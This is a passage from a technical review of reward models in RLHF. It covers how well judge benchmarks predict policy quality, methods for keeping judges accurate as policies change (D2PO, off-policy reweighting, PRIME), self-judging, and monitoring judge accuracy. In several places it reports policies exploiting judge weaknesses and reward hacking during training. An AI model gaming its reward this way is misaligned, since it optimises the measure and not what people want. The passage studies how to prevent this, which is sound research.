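The best copy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst. The unmodified model scored 1178, so four of the nine judges produced no measurable improvement. One of those four judges had 340 billion parameters, by far the most in the experiment.

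Frick and colleagues then looked for a test that takes little compute and would have predicted this order. The best was accuracy on 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from earlier Chatbot Arena users, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the final scores. The two most accurate judges on these pairs, at 66.6% and 64.6%, also trained the two best policies. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones predicted the final scores less well, probably because people also vote for qualities other than correctness. The match between a judge's overall ranking of 20 language models and the human ranking had almost no predictive value.

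A judge's accuracy in its weakest areas was slightly more informative than its average accuracy. When Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the prompt categories where each judge did worst, the correlation peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

With only nine judges, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many candidate tests overstates the highest correlation. The conditions also made accuracy more likely to predict policy quality, because DPO uses only the order of the scores, and the training prompts, test pairs and final votes mostly came from the same website.

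The original RewardBench did much worse in this experiment. Its scores correlated negatively with the votes, so judges with higher scores tended to train less popular policies. Frick and colleagues had chosen their judges partly for high RewardBench scores, and a test often predicts poorly within a group chosen for high scores on it. Developers may also have tuned their public judges to do well on this particular benchmark.

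*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the tuning explanation. It replaces most of the old benchmark's prompts with unpublished ones from real users, and in most categories a judge must find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed closely for judges that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, with a correlation of 0.97 among 17 of them, but less closely for other developers' judges.

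A judge's score on RewardBench 2 predicted its results in best-of-n selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 judges pick the best of 16 responses from a single policy on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a judge's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

A judge's RewardBench 2 score was a much weaker guide to PPO training. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, with 17 different judges. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor judges produced worse policies, but judges with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, and only the best PPO policy beat it.

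Part of this plateau may come from how the results were measured. The reported score for each judge is from the best checkpoint across runs with various settings, which hides any later decline from over-optimisation. A judge that stays reliable for longer would therefore not score higher for it. The nine tasks also mostly test skills, and there may be a limit to how much preference training can improve those, whichever judge supplies the rewards.

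The plateau held only for judges that matched the policy. Some of the judges with the highest benchmark scores had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and they often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the KL penalty. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so the judge had to share the policy's line of fine-tuning as well as its base model. Judges also did worse when their training prompts differed from the PPO prompts, though this effect was smaller.

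Malik and colleagues do not establish why the line of fine-tuning matters so much. One conjecture is that a judge that starts from the policy's own checkpoint may separate that policy's typical responses more clearly, which would give it a higher reward variance. They advise copying a high-scoring judge's training recipe in one's own training set-up instead of downloading the judge.

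## Keeping the judge accurate during training

A judge that is accurate at the start of training may become less accurate as the policy starts writing responses unlike those the judge learned from. The most direct remedy is to label some of the new responses and retrain the judge on them. Reweighting the old labels takes less work. When a program can check answers, the judge can learn continuously from the policy's own attempts.

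### Labelling current responses

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, cite Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, as an early case in which developers collected further preferences partway through training. They add that developers often choose the timing, data and training objective of such rounds ad hoc. Their own question is how to get the most from a small number of new labels. Their method, discriminator-guided DPO, keeps a separate reward model and works as follows:

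1. The reward model and the policy both train on 1,600 labelled pairs from an initial dataset.
2. The policy writes new pairs, the reward model picks the winners, and the policy takes DPO steps on these "silver" labels.
3. After every 32 to 160 new pairs, the true judge labels 2 to 10 of them. These are the "gold" labels. On most tasks, the method picks the pairs that the reward model scored most nearly equal.
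4. The reward model and the policy both train on the gold labels, and the cycle repeats.

Each gold label corrects the reward model, which then labels another 16 to 32 pairs at no annotation cost. The reward model never trains on the labels it produces.

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with exactly known rewards, using small OPT language models with 125 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The first task rewards the number of different nouns in a short text, and the second rewards using as many of 30 common words as possible. In the third, the model writes out arithmetic step by step. The fourth rewards text to which a larger language model assigns high probability and a smaller one assigns low probability.

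A reward model trained on 50,000 pairs of early responses and then left unchanged became less accurate on the current policy's pairs during training on most tasks. The drop was largest on the common words and arithmetic tasks, and at some points the model was no better than guessing. The retrained reward model stayed above chance and sometimes improved, although it had at most 5,600 gold labels. It was also more accurate than its own starting version on responses from the same stages of training. Responses becoming harder to tell apart can't explain that difference, because this would have affected both versions.

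Fresh labels helped even without a judge. On the common-words task, a policy trained with the fixed 50,000-pair reward model scored 7.8, while one trained directly on about 4,000 gold labels for its current responses scored 16.2. Reaching 16.2 required four updates on each batch of gold labels. Eight updates lowered the score to 12.3 and sixteen lowered it to 2.1, so more updates on the same labels could not replace labelling more responses.

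The retrained reward model supplies those extra labels. With it, the policy reached a higher score on two tasks and improved faster on the noun task, but the benefit on arithmetic was unclear. In one case, 100 gold labels achieved what took 300 without a reward model. (Singhal and colleagues attribute this result, a score of about 35, to the common-words task, where the maximum is 30, so it probably comes from the noun task.)

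The evidence from ordinary chat is weaker. The method improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy more than the alternatives did, using 500 new labels from GPT-4 that cost \$60. When a public reward model supplied the gold labels, retraining made the judge more accurate early in the run, but the gain was smaller than on the simpler tasks. The resulting policies showed no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval.

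Explicit reward models may also need fewer new labels than implicit ones. Singhal and colleagues gave a reward model and a separate DPO judge five new pairs from the noun task, then tested both on 250 other pairs from the same stage. The reward model's accuracy rose from 48% to 56.5%, while the DPO judge stayed at 54%, even after 50 pairs. This is weak evidence because both judges were close to chance and the margin of sampling error is about 6 points, and Singhal and colleagues call the result initial and not conclusive.

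Retraining also has to continue as long as the policy or its use keeps changing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists long-term maintenance among the practical costs of reward models, along with annotation, training and scoring.

### Reweighting the labels already collected

Ackermann and colleagues try to adapt the judge without new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, retrains the reward model on the original pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to write. If the reference policy wrote the original responses, the weight of a pair is

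$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The weight doesn't include the probability that people prefer $y_w$ because that probability is the same whichever policy wrote the pair. If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to write each response, the pair counts nine times. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss gives the best available judge for the current policy.

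With limited data, a few pairs can dominate the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a response's log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is normally distributed across the reference policy's responses. The average squared weight is then $e^{4\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and $n$ weighted pairs are about as informative as $n e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$ unweighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs:

| KL divergence | Equivalent number of unweighted pairs |
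|---|---|
| 0 | 278,496 |
| 1 | about 5,100 |
| 2 | about 93 |
| 3 | about 2 |

Policies in RLHF commonly drift much further than this. The same problem appears in Ackermann and colleagues' theory, where the bound on the judge's excess loss is proportional to the largest possible weight. If that weight is 100 times larger, guaranteeing the same loss takes about 10,000 times as much data.

They therefore flatten the weights in their language experiments. They first replace the ratio $w$ with $w/(0.9 + 0.1w)$, which can't exceed 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, and even a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.90. The judge trains on nearly equal weights, which avoids the variance but also removes most of the correction.

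In theory the judge needs retraining after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain it after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also reset the value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards. They then make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reasoning that the policy should stay close to the responses on which the new judge is accurate.

An 8-billion-parameter golden reward model labelled the pairs and compared the finished policies' responses with those in the dataset. These are the win rates after three rounds, which include two retrainings:

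| Task and policy | DPO | Online training, fixed judge | Online training, reweighted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

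The first row averages three seeds, and the others come from single runs. The gains also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the golden model, with the win rate for Pythia 1B summaries rising from 57.0% to 70.4%. Training time increased only modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes, because writing new responses takes much longer than retraining the judge.

The full method works well, but the experiments don't show that reweighting is the reason. In a single-seed test on summaries, the win rate was 59.6% with the fixed judge and 71.7% with the full method. Changing only the KL reference and keeping the original judge gave 67.5%, so that change accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Some of the rest could come simply from training a second and third judge, since a new judge may not share the particular mistakes the policy has learned to exploit. The comparison doesn't include a judge retrained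 with equal weights, which would test this.

Changing the strength of the weights also produced no clear trend. With exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, and without the cap of 10, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for the fixed judge. Ackermann and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on the current policy's pairs only in their toy task, where they used the full weights. The toy result shows that reweighting can restore accuracy, but the language policies may have improved for other reasons.

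Reweighting also requires the probability of each response under the model that generated it, which developers often don't have for public datasets. And it can't supply information about responses missing from the data, so if the policy develops a behavior that appears in none of the original responses, reweighting can't train the judge to score it as people would.

### Updating the judge from checked answers

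In mathematics and programming, a program can often label new responses by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running tests. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels to retrain a judge at every step of training. The method, PRIME, still needs a judge because the program only checks the finished answer. The judge, a process reward model, estimates how much each token contributed to that answer.

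The judge is a language model $\pi_\phi$ that starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model, as the policy does, and then trains separately. Its score for the token $y_t$ is an implicit reward,

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

and the scores of all the tokens add up to the implicit reward of the response, $r_\phi(y)$. Nobody has to label individual steps. If $o$ is the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the judge minimises

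$$-\,o \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big).$$

This loss treats $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ as the probability that the answer is correct. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in PRIME, a prediction of 90% requires the judge to assign the solution about $e^{44}$ times the probability that the reference model assigns it. Because the per-token ratios multiply, a solution of several hundred tokens can reach this total with a modest ratio at each token.

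At each step of training:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and the program checks them.
2. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, which also keeps the judge's correct and incorrect examples in balance.
3. The judge trains on the checked solutions and scores their tokens.
4. The policy trains on a combination of the token scores and the program's verdicts.

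*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of judge, found that extra labels for individual steps did not improve it further. Adding more solutions per problem helped more than adding problems.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy. Its average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 28.8 to 41.0 after 240 steps, while a policy trained only on the program's verdicts reached 36.9. Training used the same correct labels for both policies, so the difference comes from spreading the credit over tokens.

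To test the value of updating, Cui and colleagues also used a process reward model that had already trained on additional solutions, either leaving it fixed or updating it during the run. Both versions trained worse policies than the judge that started from the supervised model and learned only during the run. Cui and colleagues describe online updating as key to the method's success. The comparison measures the policy's results, which depend on more than the judge's accuracy because the program's verdicts also train the policy directly. The worse result from a judge with more prior training resembles the earlier PPO result, in which high-scoring judges failed when they came from a different line of fine-tuning.

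Liu and colleagues report that other process reward models can lead to severe reward hacking during online training, and that rewarding only the final outcome sometimes works better. PRIME has some protection because the program's verdict remains part of the reward. A policy that got a high score from the judge for a wrong solution would still miss the reward for a correct one.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents that take a series of actions. It trains the judge on pairs of attempts with a DPO loss, using the previous version of the policy as the reference instead of the starting model. The paper claims that PRIME works only with binary outcomes, which seems too strong, since Cui and colleagues set a program's reward to the fraction of tests it passes.

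With any of these methods, a judge that is updated as the policy changes still needs preference labels from people or another model on tasks that a program can't check. For example, no program can check which of two condolence letters people would prefer.

### When the policy judges its own responses

A policy can judge its own responses through its implicit reward. A developer can also show it the responses and ask which is better, and it then writes an answer as it would to any other question. Singhal and colleagues point out that the implicit method gives usable results even for models too weak to judge responses when asked.

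Labels from the implicit reward tell the policy nothing new about what people prefer. Suppose the policy labels a pair whose log-ratio margin is $\rho$, and $p$ is the probability that the label gives to the first response being better. The slope of the DPO loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \rho} = -\beta\,\big(p - \sigma(\beta\rho)\big).$$

If the policy's own probability is used as the label, then $p = \sigma(\beta\rho)$ and the slope is zero, so training on the pair doesn't change the policy. If the label is only the policy's choice of winner, then $p$ is 1 or 0, and training makes the policy more confident in that choice, right or wrong. The policy can still improve if its choices are mostly right, because the update shifts probability towards new responses that resemble good ones. But Tang and colleagues found that policies judged pairs of their own samples with about chance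 accuracy, so most of these labels would be noise.

Singhal and colleagues compared two versions of their method. One took silver labels from the policy's implicit reward, and the other took them from a separate DPO model trained only on gold labels. The separate DPO model worked about as well as a reward model overall, but the self-judging policy failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on common words. Both judges used implicit rewards, so the scoring method can't explain the failure. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training on its own noisy labels damaged the policy's ability to judge.

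Self-judging did best on the fourth task, where the true reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of a larger and a smaller language model. That difference has the same form as an implicit reward, so a policy that learns to write like the larger model also becomes a good judge. This exception suggests that self-judging can work when judging and writing require almost the same knowledge. For ordinary preferences, Lin and colleagues found that a separate explicit judge improved a policy more than the policy's own implicit reward did.

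Another way to produce labels without people is to treat the policy's most common answer as the best one. Ackermann and colleagues sampled ten responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and marked one from the largest group as the winner. Retraining the judge on these labels gave a win rate of 57.1% on Pythia 1B summaries, compared with 62.9% without retraining, and results varied widely between seeds. Retraining helped slightly with Pythia 1B on chat but lowered the win rate on both tasks with Qwen. Choosing the most common answer can filter out occasional mistakes, but it reinforces any that the policy makes consistently.

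Asking the policy for a verdict has more potential. The policy can read the whole response before judging it and may recognise a mistake that it would often make while writing. Training on that verdict then uses what the policy has already learned to change how it writes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) cites work by Feng and colleagues in which language models developed an ability to judge reasoning steps during reinforcement learning, without separate training for it. But a policy that has learned a false claim may both state it and approve it. More rounds of judging won't correct that error, though an outside check, such as a test or a reliable document, can.

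Developers already use prompted self-judging at scale. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers using rubrics, and Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses against a rubric. Neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated, so that answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* also cites work from 2025 that trains a generator and a verifier together. This can keep the two matched, but it keeps the verifier accurate only if some labels come from outside the pair.

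### Measuring accuracy on fresh samples

To find out whether the judge is still accurate, developers have to test it on the current policy's responses, using labels that weren't used to train it. They can't tell from a rising reward or from the judge's accuracy on the original validation pairs. At regular intervals, they sample two responses from the current policy for each held-out prompt, with the same sampling settings as in training. People, or a model unrelated to the judge, then pick the better response without seeing the judge's scores.

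The test pairs have to be a random sample. If developers test the judge on labels they collected for retraining, the result can be misleading, because the method of Singhal and colleagues mostly chooses near-ties, and accuracy on those would probably be lower than on typical pairs. Labels used for retraining also can't independently test the retrained judge.

Small samples will miss substantial changes. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65% requires about 330 pairs at each of the two checkpoints, and a fall from 75% to 70% requires about 1,250. At the price Singhal and colleagues paid for GPT-4 labels, 330 pairs would cost about \$40. Human labels cost more, but a small set of them can show whether the labelling model still agrees with people on the new responses.

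Some of the pairs should compare a current response with one from an earlier policy, to catch any habit that the judge overrates and all the current responses share. Scoring the same pairs with both the original and the retrained judge shows whether a drop in accuracy comes from a worse judge or from harder comparisons.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* gives an example of continuous monitoring where labels can be produced automatically. Each of its main runs logged 25,600 answers to mathematics problems, with 100 steps, 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. Every answer was checked against an answer key, but the results affected the policy only in the run that trained on the key. The judge had 26 billion parameters and the policy had 1.7 billion. The judge's scores were calibrated only once, on 1,024 answers from other language models.

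Throughout the run, the judge's average score was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true success rate. A second judge, built on the same 27-billion-parameter base model but using its ordinary next-token probabilities, was 0.09 to 0.13 below. When only one of eight answers was correct, the first judge scored it highest 59.3% of the time and the second 52.3%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These ranking figures pool the whole run, so they don't show whether ranking improved or worsened as the policy changed.

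The better judge did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the first judge and to 75.5% with the second. The 1.3-point difference between the two results is within the margin of error. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%.

The judge was cautious in the main run, but overconfident in a separate run on problems that the policy usually failed. There it gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. The judge had not been retrained, and became overconfident because the problems were harder. The share of wrong answers that it accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit it. Monitoring the judge only on problems of mixed difficulty could have missed the overconfidence.

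Each result comes from one seed and one small policy, and the company that built the first judge also ran the study. The judge estimates, without access to the answer key, whether a final answer is correct, not which of two responses people prefer. Preferences have no answer key, so monitoring a preference judge at this scale would require either 25,600 independent labels per run or a golden model whose agreement with people would also need checking.
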